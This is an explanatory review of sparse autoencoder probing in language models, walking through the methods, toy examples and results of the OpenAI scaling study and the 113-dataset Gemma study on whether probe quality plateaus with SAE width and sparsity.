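# Sparse autoencoder probing and the reported plateau with scale

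## What sparse autoencoder probing measures, and what a plateau would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs hoping that each number will track one recognisable concept, such as French text or a favourable review. It is hard to check whether the numbers do, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Probing is one partial check. Researchers take texts that people have labelled for a concept and measure how well a simple classifier, the probe, predicts those labels from the SAE's numbers.

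SAEs have grown quickly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Some studies report that longer lists make better probes. Others report that scores level off or fall as the list grows or as its sparsity changes. These latter findings are loosely called the "plateau effect", but they come from different models, probes and settings, and may not share a cause.

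### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of $d$ numbers, called the activation, for every token. Most SAE studies take activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) tried the method on small open models, including Pythia-70M, which has a $d$ of 512.

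A single entry of such a vector rarely means anything by itself. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the $d$-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap. This works only if few concepts are present at once. An SAE relies on this sparsity and is trained to reconstruct each activation from a small number of directions in a large set.

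It has two halves. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, the encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ holds $n$ offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The $n$ entries of $z$ are the latents, and $n$ is the width of the SAE. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the rebuilt activation, scaled by $z_i$. The decoder also always adds the fixed vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$.

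Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small, on average, over a large stock of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. It multiplies $\lVert z \rVert_1$, the sum of the latents' values (none of them negative), by the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

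Researchers want a low L0, which is the average number of non-zero latents per token. Because L0 is a count, it changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the loss penalizes the sum of the latent values instead. This penalty also shrinks latents that should be active, which harms the reconstruction. In addition, halving every latent and doubling every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing $\hat{x}$ or L0, so implementations usually fix the length of each decoder direction at one.

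### Controlling L0

Under this loss L0 is a by-product. A researcher who wants 50 active latents has to guess a $\lambda$, train, count, and try again.

The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues drops the sparsity penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. Its encoder computes all $n$ values, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero, so L0 is $k$ by construction. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much there is to represent.

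Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the TopK rule by keeping the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so $k$ becomes an average. In their trained SAE, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they use a fixed threshold instead, which they estimate by averaging the smallest surviving value over a number of batches. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this threshold keeps an input's latents from depending on the rest of the batch. Probing studies sometimes make a similar change. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ for GPT-4o and then, for probing, replaced the TopK rule with one threshold for all latents, chosen so that 64 were active per token on average.

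JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, give each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. A value above $\theta_i$ passes through unchanged and a value below it becomes zero, and training adjusts the thresholds along with everything else. Here $\lambda$ survives. It multiplies the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values:

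$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the count of non-zero entries. (The missing slope is still a problem; the training method estimates one from values that land close to a threshold.) So L0 remains something to search for. To match TopK SAEs with 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues needed coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on the small model GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a variant that does aim at a chosen L0. It replaces the count in the penalty with $(\lVert z \rVert_0 / L_0^{\mathrm{target}} - 1)^2$, which grows as the count departs from the target in either direction, and with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 their SAEs ended close to their targets.

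L0 is the figure to look for when comparing probing results, because values of $\lambda$ are not comparable across set-ups. A curve plotted against $\lambda$ also runs in the opposite direction from the same curve plotted against L0.

### The probing procedure

Sparse probing was first used on neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a model keeps a concept in one neuron or spreads it over many, so they trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons and measured how performance changed with the number allowed. They did this for more than 100 concepts in seven models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues applied the idea to SAE latents, fitting a separate one-latent probe to every latent and recording the best. Later studies mostly use the method described below, which takes less compute. The probe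 size, $m$, is the number of latents the probe may use. Most papers call it $k$, which is easy to confuse with the $k$ of TopK.

The researcher takes texts with yes-or-no labels, runs them through the language model, and encodes the activations at one layer with the SAE. This gives a list of latent activations for each token, but the probe needs one list per text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use only the last token's list in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study with 113 labelled datasets, whereas Karvonen and colleagues average each latent over the whole text.

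Next comes the ranking. For every latent $i$ the researcher computes two averages: $\mu_i^{+}$, its mean value on the positive training texts, and $\mu_i^{-}$, its mean value on the negative ones. The gap between them is

$$g_i = \lvert \mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-} \rvert$$

and the probe keeps the $m$ latents with the largest gaps. This is a shortcut. The best set of $m$ latents need not consist of the $m$ best individual latents, but the number of possible sets is far too large to search, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the simple ranking does about as well as more elaborate methods.

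A logistic regression on the chosen latents then gives each text a probability of being positive, $p = \sigma(b + \sum_i w_i z_i)$. Training fits the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The last step is to score the probe on texts not used in the ranking or the fitting.

Papers score probes with different metrics, and a gap of 0.02 in one metric can't be compared directly with a gap of 0.02 in another. Kantamneni and colleagues use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a random positive text a higher probability than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. The curve plots the share of positives the probe flags against the share of negatives it flags as the cut-off moves, so the AUC does not depend on any particular cut-off.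 Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy, Gurnee and colleagues report the F1 score (which combines the share of flagged texts that are truly positive with the share of positives that the probe flags), and Gao and colleagues report the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better.

An invented example shows the machinery at work. Suppose an SAE has three latents and the task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with eight training texts:

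| Training text | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Favourable 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Favourable 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Favourable 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfavourable 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unfavourable 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfavourable 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unfavourable 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Latent A averages 3.00 on the favourable texts and 0.25 on the unfavourable ones, a gap of 2.75. The gap is 0.50 for B and 0.75 for C. With $m = 1$, the probe keeps only A, which has the largest gap, and an ordinary logistic fit gives a weight of about 1.3 and an offset of about −1.6. The predicted probability that a text is favourable is then 0.17 when A is 0 and 0.97 when A is 4.

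In an example with six held-out texts, A is 4, 2 and 0 on the three favourable ones and 0, 0 and 1 on the three unfavourable ones. Comparing each favourable text with each unfavourable one gives nine pairs. The favourable texts at 4 and 2 are higher in all six of their pairs. The one at 0 ties twice and is lower once, which adds 1 because each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78.

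With $m = 2$ the probe also uses C. On the training texts, the sum A + C separates the classes (3 or more for every favourable text, 1 or less for every unfavourable one), and a lightly regularised fit gives the two latents nearly equal weights. If C is 0, 0 and 2 on the held-out favourable texts and 0, 1 and 0 on the unfavourable ones, the sums are 4, 2 and 2 for the favourable texts and 0, 1 and 1 for the unfavourable ones, so the AUC is 1.

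A high score shows that a few latents correlate with a set of labels, but those latents may not represent the concept the labels were meant to capture. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If all the texts are names of people, a latent for anything political will score well, and if the negative examples are random tokens, so will a latent for people in general.

A sparse probe also measures something different from a dense probe, which skips the SAE and uses all $d$ entries of $x$. The encoder computes $z$ from $x$, so the latents cannot hold information about a label that $x$ lacks. An SAE can help only by putting the information in a more usable form, for instance one that reduces overfitting when labelled texts are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues test whether SAEs help in this way. Karvonen and colleagues use sparse probing as a diagnostic, and they concentrate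 on $m = 1$ because they want to know whether one latent matches one concept.

### The quantities that "scale" can refer to

At least five things can grow in such an experiment, and papers use the word "scale" for several of them.

| Quantity | What it changes | Values in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Width $n$ | How many latents there are to choose from | About 4,000 to 65,000 in the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained; up to 16 million in Gao and colleagues |
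| L0 (through $\lambda$ or $k$) | How many latents are active on a token | 20 to 1,000 in Karvonen and colleagues |
| Probe size $m$ | How many latents the probe may use | 1, 2 and 5 in Karvonen and colleagues; mainly 16 and 128 in Kantamneni and colleagues |
| SAE training data | How many tokens the SAE trains on | 500 million in Karvonen and colleagues; 40 billion for the largest SAE of Gao and colleagues |
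| Labelled texts | How many examples the probe trains on | 4,000 per task in Karvonen and colleagues; 2 to 1,024 in Kantamneni and colleagues |

A probing score depends on all five, and plotting it against one of them means fixing the other four at particular values. For example, if we widen the toy SAE from three latents to 3,000 and every new latent responds to something unrelated to praise or blame, the one-latent probe still picks A and scores 0.78, so the curve against width is flat. But moving from $m = 1$ to $m = 2$ raises the score to 1 at any of those widths.

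Sparsity behaves differently again. Keep $m$ at 1 and impose a threshold that zeroes every value below 1.5. The unfavourable text with A at 1 drops to zero, and the AUC rises from 0.78 to 0.83. Raise the threshold to 2.5 and the favourable text with A at 2 vanishes as well, which brings the AUC down to 0.67. The score has passed through a peak at constant width and constant probe size. (Real experiments usually retrain the SAE for each L0, so the latents themselves change too, and the toy case isolates only one of the ways in which sparsity can matter.)

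Comparisons across SAE widths seldom isolate the effect of width. Changing the width of an SAE trained with a fixed $\lambda$ may also change its L0. Wider SAEs also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows with its width $n$, roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of every width on the same 500 million tokens. If those exponents carry over to their models, an SAE sixteen times as wide would need five or six times the data, so scores that stay flat as width increases might have risen if every SAE had been fully trained.

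### Four findings under one name

The simplest result that could be called a plateau is a probe score that stays level as SAE width grows. Kantamneni and colleagues report this for SAEs on Gemma-2-9B. Possible explanations for why thousands of extra latents don't improve the score include latents that split a concept into narrower ones and latents that take over some of a concept's cases.

A probe score that peaks and then falls has not plateaued. Gao and colleagues saw their probe score rise and then drop as the number of active latents (L0) increased, and Karvonen and colleagues found that a moderate L0 sometimes works best. This pattern suggests choosing a better L0. It can look like a plateau when an experiment tests only a few settings near the peak.

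"Plateau" can also refer to the lack of gains from newer SAE designs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. This trend is over publication date, not SAE size. If the result holds, the newer designs' better reconstructions at a given L0 do not lead to much better probes.

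Another criticism is that SAE probes score below dense probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues also report as an average over their datasets. That comparison doesn't show how scores change with width. They could rise steadily and remain below the dense probe, or stay flat above it. The baseline also matters a good deal. Every SAE in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark beats a probe restricted to $m$ raw entries of the activation, which is a far weaker baseline than a probe on all of them.

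No single paper establishes all four findings. Kantamneni and colleagues come closest with three, but in their data probes improve as L0 rises, with no later decline. Gao and colleagues found that probe quality rises and then falls with L0, but they also found that more latents generally improved their probes, which is nearly the opposite of a plateau. Karvonen and colleagues agree that L0 matters, but found that one newer design, the Matryoshka SAE (whose nested subsets of latents must each rebuild the activation), did better on probing than the others within the usual range of L0. The three findings of Kantamneni and colleagues also come from more than one set of SAEs. They measured the effect of width on Gemma-2-9B, but compared designs using SAEs of about 16,000 latents that Karvonen and colleagues had trained for the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

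## OpenAI's 2024 scaling study: probes improved with more latents

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 Small, SAEs with more latents generally made better one-latent probes. This is the main early evidence that scale helps probing, and it came nine months before Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs and found trends that the older measures miss. Gao's team mainly wanted a recipe for training very large SAEs, and measured probing on the side to check whether the extra latents were useful. Reconstruction error could not show this, because an SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1 could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, and those latents would be useless.

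### Keeping millions of latents in use

The team trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and on a family of models that share GPT-4's architecture, up to GPT-4 itself. They took activations from roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of the way through each network (layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 Small), where they expected to find many concepts before the model specialised in predicting the next token. The texts were only 64 tokens long, which the team thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

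Widening an SAE doesn't help a probe if the new latents never activate. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead when it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their test runs died. They cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Plotting probing scores against the nominal width of such an SAE overstates how many latents the probes could use.

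Two changes to the training solved most of the problem. The team started each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, so that a latent initially responds to the same direction that it writes. They also added a second loss. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is what the SAE failed to rebuild, the dead latents with the largest values (typically 512 of them) try to rebuild $e$, giving $\hat{e}$, and the total becomes

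$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. This sends a training signal to latents that the TopK rule never selects, for about 10% more compute. In the SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

### The one-latent probe loss

For probing, the team collected 61 yes-or-no classification datasets. Twenty-one concern a particular two-word phrase, such as "blood pressure" or "trial court", and nine concern the language of a text from the European Parliament. Eight cover facts about people, such as whether someone is alive or is an athlete, and four cover the topic of a news story. The rest include product reviews, toxic comments, grammatical acceptability, moral judgements and several question-answering sets. About half of the tasks therefore concern a phrase or a language, which a reader can spot on the surface of the text, and this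 affects what an average over all the datasets can show.

For each task, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to every latent and kept the lowest cross-entropy:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. Gao and colleagues then averaged the result over the tasks. (The 2024 preprint omits the minus signs; they restored them in the 2025 conference version.) The SAE with 16 million latents requires about a billion fits, but each has only two parameters, and the team considered that the measure took little compute.

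Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes. When a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss on that text is 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. In the toy example of eight reviews, the fitted probe on latent A has an average loss of about 0.38, and more than half of that comes from one favourable text on which A is zero. Probes on B and C cannot achieve a loss below 0.58, so A's loss is recorded as the score. A score near 0.69 on a balanced task means that no latent in the SAE predicts the label noticeably better than chance.

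Unlike most later measures, this one uses the value of $z_i$ before the TopK rule is applied, so the probe still receives a number from a latent that TopK would set to zero. That number is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a constant. The probe loss therefore measures how well the best of the SAE's $n$ encoder directions separates the two classes, whether or not the latent would have been active on the text. L0 can affect the score only through the directions that the encoder learns in training, whereas in the toy example a higher threshold changed the AUC by setting small values to zero.

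### Width and L0 on GPT-2 Small

The team trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small over a grid of widths and L0 values and computed the probe loss for each. The loss generally fell as the number of latents grew, although taking the minimum over more latents also lowers it by chance. Three other measures generally improved with width too: how well the language model predicts text from the rebuilt activations, how well simple token patterns describe when a latent activates, and how few of the model's predictions change when a researcher switches a latent off.

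Gao and colleagues do not state how much each doubling of width improved probe loss, which is the most important number for discussing a plateau. They published the grid as a coloured plot with no table of losses, and they fitted a scaling law to reconstruction error but not to probe loss. Their conclusion is about the direction of the effect. It remains open whether the gains were already shrinking at the widest settings. Shrinking gains alone would not show a plateau, because gains also shrink under any power law.

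They also called the metric "quite noisy" and thought that more varied and better tasks would improve it. The noise makes small differences between neighbouring widths hard to interpret. Averaging across tasks also makes the trend harder to interpret, because tasks for which no single latent exists at any width would keep the average high, while a few phrases or languages that gain their own latent could account for the whole improvement. Their main reservation was that the metric relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural for a language model to represent.

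Raising L0 improved probe scores up to a point, but they were worse at an L0 of 512, which is two-thirds of the activation's 768 dimensions. By then, many latents were active on a large share of tokens. Token patterns described the latents best when L0 was low, so no single L0 was best for both probing and explanation. In a forum discussion of the paper, one author wrote that they did not yet know how to set $k$ for the most interpretable latents, and recommended training several SAEs.

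TopK SAEs generally had better probe scores than SAEs with the older ReLU design at a similar L0, and both did much better than individual channels of the residual stream. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, SAEs on later layers recovered the labelled concepts better, while latents from earlier layers were easier to describe with token patterns. Whether probe scores rise or stay flat with scale may also depend on the layer and the model.

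### The GPT-4 results

The appendix tracks the probe loss of three GPT-4 SAEs, with roughly 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents, during training. The loss fell throughout, although training used no labels, and the SAEs beat a baseline of 0.600, the loss of the best single residual-stream channels. This supports the idea that learning to reconstruct activations sparsely also recovers concepts that people recognise.

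The baseline is weak, however. Predicting 50% for each class on balanced tasks gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.693, and picking the best channel for each task lowers this by less than 0.1, as expected under superposition.

The GPT-4 runs are harder to use as evidence about width than the grid on GPT-2 Small. The largest SAE, with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens, and latents that scored well on the probe tasks only started to develop after about 10 billion. If training had stopped earlier, the SAE would have looked far less useful. The team also lacked the compute to train it to convergence, so comparing it with the narrower GPT-4 SAEs mixes the effect of width with that of incomplete training.

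### The scaling law for reconstruction

Reconstruction error gave the study its cleanest trends. Gao and colleagues divide the error by that of a trivial method, which always predicts the average activation. A value of 1 means that the SAE is no better than the average and 0 means a perfect reconstruction. For GPT-4 SAEs trained to convergence, they fitted a formula in the width $n$ and the L0, written $k$. With the six fitted constants filled in, it reads:

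$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

With $k$ fixed, the left-hand term is a power law in $n$ with exponent $-0.017-0.042\ln k$. The right-hand term, known as the irreducible loss, does not change with the SAE's width.

Take $k=32$, so that $\ln k$ is 3.466. The exponent is then $-0.017-0.042\times 3.466$, or about −0.163. For $n=2^{17}$, which is 131,072 latents, the two terms are

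$$L(2^{17},32)=e^{-1.514}+e^{-1.615}\approx 0.220+0.199=0.419$$

and for $n=2^{24}$, about 16.8 million,

$$L(2^{24},32)=e^{-2.303}+e^{-1.615}\approx 0.100+0.199=0.299$$

Making the SAE 128 times as wide thus cuts the error from 0.42 to 0.30, and the error approaches a floor just under 0.20. Each doubling removes about 11% of the error above that floor. The doubling from $2^{17}$ to $2^{18}$ latents lowers the error by 0.023, while the one from $2^{23}$ to $2^{24}$ lowers it by only 0.012.

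The same constants show how L0 and width trade off:

| L0 | Error at $2^{17}$ latents | Error at $2^{20}$ latents | Error at $2^{24}$ latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.419 | 0.356 | 0.299 | 0.199 |
| 128 | 0.336 | 0.277 | 0.231 | 0.177 |

At $2^{17}$ latents, raising L0 (the number of active latents) from 32 to 128 lowers the error about as much as making the SAE nearly twenty times wider at an L0 of 32. Width also helps more at the higher L0, where each doubling removes about 14% of the excess error above the floor. If two SAEs differ in both width and L0, even a small difference in L0 can hide an effect of width on reconstruction or be mistaken for one.

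The values for $2^{24}$ are extrapolations. The fit used SAEs with roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand latents, and the 16-million-latent SAE was excluded because it had not converged. The formula also fails when $k$ approaches the activation's dimension, since reconstruction then becomes trivial. The formula is also specific to GPT-4. At a fixed $k$, larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width grew.

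### What the floor means

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, because a large enough SAE can in principle rebuild any activation exactly. They included the constant because the fit was substantially worse without it, and said they did not fully understand it. They hypothesized that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some close to pure noise. An SAE compresses structure well because the same directions recur across many tokens, but noise has no recurring directions to learn.

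They tested part of this idea by training SAEs on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions and 32 active latents. The error fell as a power of width, with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 Small. Halving the error would therefore take an SAE about 14 times as wide for the GPT-2 Small activations, but more than 30 million times as wide for the Gaussian data. An error component that falls this slowly would look constant over any range of widths anyone is likely to train, and the floor may be such a component. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain such noise.

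The size of the floor is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues separately fit error against training compute for GPT-4 and found a constant of 0.09, while the joint formula gives floors between 0.20 and 0.16 for $k$ from 32 to 512. These estimates differ by nearly a factor of two even though both come from SAEs on the same model, which is a reason not to treat either as a property of GPT-4.

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct matters to the language model. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of the 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. But a floor in reconstruction error does not imply a floor in probe loss, because the error is summed over the entire activation, while a probe needs only one direction. Suppose a concept accounts for a thousandth of the variation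 in the activations, and a wider SAE gains a perfect latent for it. The normalised error falls by at most 0.001, but the probe loss for that concept could drop from 0.6 to nearly zero. The encoder also takes the full activation as input, so a latent's value can carry information about a label that the decoder fails to reconstruct.

On the texts used for fitting, Gao and colleagues' probe loss cannot fall below that of an unrestricted dense logistic probe, however many latents the SAE has. This is because each one-latent probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, and the dense probe can choose any such sum. The lower bound can be very low. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that dense linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on kinds of text absent from the probes' training data. Gao and colleagues compared their latents only with single channels,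 so their results do not show how much the widest SAEs could still have improved.

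## The 113-dataset study: width hardly mattered

In February 2025, eight months after Gao and colleagues reported that more latents generally made better probes, Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made almost no difference on Gemma-2-9B. They mainly wanted to know whether an SAE helps someone who can already train ordinary probes, and they measured the effects of width, L0 and probe size to decide which SAEs to use. They published the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 with its negative conclusion unchanged.

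### Tasks, models and probes

The 113 tasks come from public datasets and earlier probing work. Twenty-one of them involve detecting a particular two-word phrase in a text, and some of these, such as "blood pressure" and "trial court", also appear among Gao and colleagues' tasks. Others involve determining which US state a place is in, whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a news story is fake, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The team deliberately included tasks it expected to be hard. The texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the team cut longer ones from the beginning to keep the last token, which the probes use.

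The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Kantamneni and colleagues first ran ordinary probes at several layers of Gemma-2-9B, found that layer 20 performed best on average, and used that layer for everything else on this model.

They compared SAE probes with five methods that work directly on the activation:

- logistic regression on all its entries;
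- PCA regression, which first compresses the activations to the directions along which they vary most;
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training activations;
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees;
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

Each method used whichever of its ten settings had the best AUC on validation data, which are labelled texts held back from fitting. SAE probes used only logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero, so a probe allowed 128 latents can end up using fewer. Among the five baselines, plain logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC, so the main competitor to SAE probes is a simple dense linear probe.

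### Width, L0 and probe size

To study scaling, the team used every Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20, whose widths span a 64-fold range from about 16,000 to about 1 million latents. On each dataset they trained probes of many sizes $m$ on up to 1,024 labelled texts and averaged the test AUC.

The paper averaged its results over datasets, probe sizes and L0 values, and found that narrower SAEs did slightly better. It describes the decline with width as clear but its slope as almost zero. It plots these averages without giving a figure for the slope, so the size of the decline is hard to compare with other results. It concluded that width was unimportant and kept three widths (16,000, 131,000 and 1 million) for the rest of the study.

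L0 and $m$ mattered more than width. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, perhaps because they lose less of the activation. The team therefore used the highest available L0 at each of the three widths. For one SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 193, they also measured probe performance on every dataset as $m$ doubled repeatedly from 1 to 512. Performance rose throughout on nearly all the datasets, usually smoothly. On a few, it jumped at a particular $m$, which would be expected if an important latent ranked low by the difference in means and so entered the probe late.

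Separate lists of scores in the appendices show the sizes involved more clearly. Each single latent below is the best of the 128 top-ranked latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114. The probes with $m = 128$ use two other SAEs.

| Task | Best single latent | $m = 128$, L0 of 68 | $m = 128$, L0 of 408 | Dense logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
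| Fake news | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Basketball players | 0.943 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Spam messages | 0.907 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| AI or human text | 0.816 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.975 |
| Questions about belief states | 0.638 | 0.953 | 0.966 | 0.985 |

The table is not a clean test of $m$ or L0 because its columns use different SAEs, but the benefit of more latents clearly depends on the task. One latent is enough for "living room", while the task on belief states gains more than 0.3 from a larger probe. Raising L0 from 68 to 408 makes little difference in these rows, but it increases the AUC from 0.880 to 0.938 on a multiple-choice arithmetic task and from 0.892 to 0.947 on headlines about Iran. Dense probes still do better on those two tasks, scoring 0.979 and 0.991.

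### What the averages can hide

Many of the tasks leave almost no room for improvement. In a random sample of 60 tasks, dense logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.99 or higher on at least 21, and SAE probes often came close. Width can only matter on the remaining tasks, and averaging over all 113 dilutes any effect it has on them. If a wider SAE raised the AUC by 0.05 on ten tasks and changed nothing elsewhere, the average would rise by only about 0.004.

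Some tasks can be solved without detecting the concept they are meant to test. A single latent separates the classes in three news-topic tasks with an AUC of about 0.99, and the same latent scores 1.000 on a task of identifying short texts. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was detecting text length. Finer news concepts could hardly improve on an AUC of 0.99, so these tasks are a poor test of whether wider SAEs contain better latents for news topics.

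Averaging over $m$ can hide effects that cancel, so a flat average does not rule out that wider SAEs split concepts into narrower latents. Splitting makes a probe with $m = 1$ worse, because no single latent covers all the cases, but a probe with $m = 128$ can combine the pieces and may even benefit from the finer detail. As an invented example, suppose that the AUCs at $m = 1$, 16 and 128 are 0.80, 0.88 and 0.92 for a narrow SAE, and 0.74, 0.90 and 0.95 for a wide one. The averages are 0.867 and 0.863, which are nearly equal even though width changed the score at every probe size.

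L0 may also differ between widths. If the wider SAEs are sparser, their average is lower for a reason that has little to do with width. This is less of a concern because the team also plotted width and L0 separately and still found that width had minimal effect. But that plot also averages over $m$, so it doesn't show whether splitting hurts the smallest probes.

Which SAE looks best can also depend on how the results are summarised. In preliminary work on about 60 datasets, the same group had picked the widest SAE, with 1 million latents and an L0 of 193, as the best for probing. They used probes with 100 latents and counted how often each SAE beat the baselines across training sets of different sizes. A count of wins doesn't measure the margins, so it can favour a different SAE from the one with the highest average AUC. The earlier result is also consistent with width helping large probes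 and hurting small ones, but too many things changed between the two experiments to attribute the difference to $m$.

The disagreement with Gao and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. They scored only the single best latent, while Kantamneni and colleagues averaged over probe sizes and tested no SAE with fewer than 16,000 latents. If an SAE of that size already has usable latents for most of these familiar concepts, probing performance would stay flat at larger widths even if it had risen steeply at smaller ones. Neither study tests this directly, since they share no model and no range of widths relative to the activation's dimension.

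The flat curve comes from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and the study did not check it on a second model. The team repeated its main comparisons on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but used only one SAE, a TopK SAE at layer 16 with a width of 128,000 and an L0 of 55, from another public collection, Llama Scope. The replication is therefore evidence about whether SAE probes beat dense probes, but not about the effect of width.

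### The "quiver of arrows" test

The team's main test measures whether SAE probes would improve results for a practitioner who already has the five baselines. They call it the "quiver of arrows" because each probing method is an arrow, and the practitioner chooses one for each task without seeing the test data.

Let $B$ be the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes. Write $V(p)$ for the validation AUC of a probe $p$ and $T(p)$ for its test AUC. The practitioner picks the probe with the highest $V$, first from $B$ alone and then from $B$ and $S$ together. The value of having SAE probes is the difference between the resulting test scores:

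$$\Delta = T\Big(\arg\max_{p\,\in\,B\cup S} V(p)\Big) - T\Big(\arg\max_{p\,\in\,B} V(p)\Big)$$

Suppose logistic regression has the best validation score among the baselines, 0.91, and a test score of 0.90. If an SAE probe scores 0.92 on validation and 0.89 on test, the practitioner switches to it and the test score drops by 0.01. If the SAE probe scores only 0.90 on validation, the practitioner keeps logistic regression and $\Delta$ is zero, whatever the SAE probe's test score.

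This guards against the easy mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting the best test score. Some of the apparent gain is then luck, and nobody could have known in advance which probe to use. Kantamneni and Engels, the two lead authors, describe making this mistake themselves in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025). When the team took the best test scores, SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but validation scores could not reliably identify the winning method.

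In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training texts, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test AUC fell slightly. The team had expected no gain here, because a shortlist of concepts adds little when a dense probe has plenty of training data.

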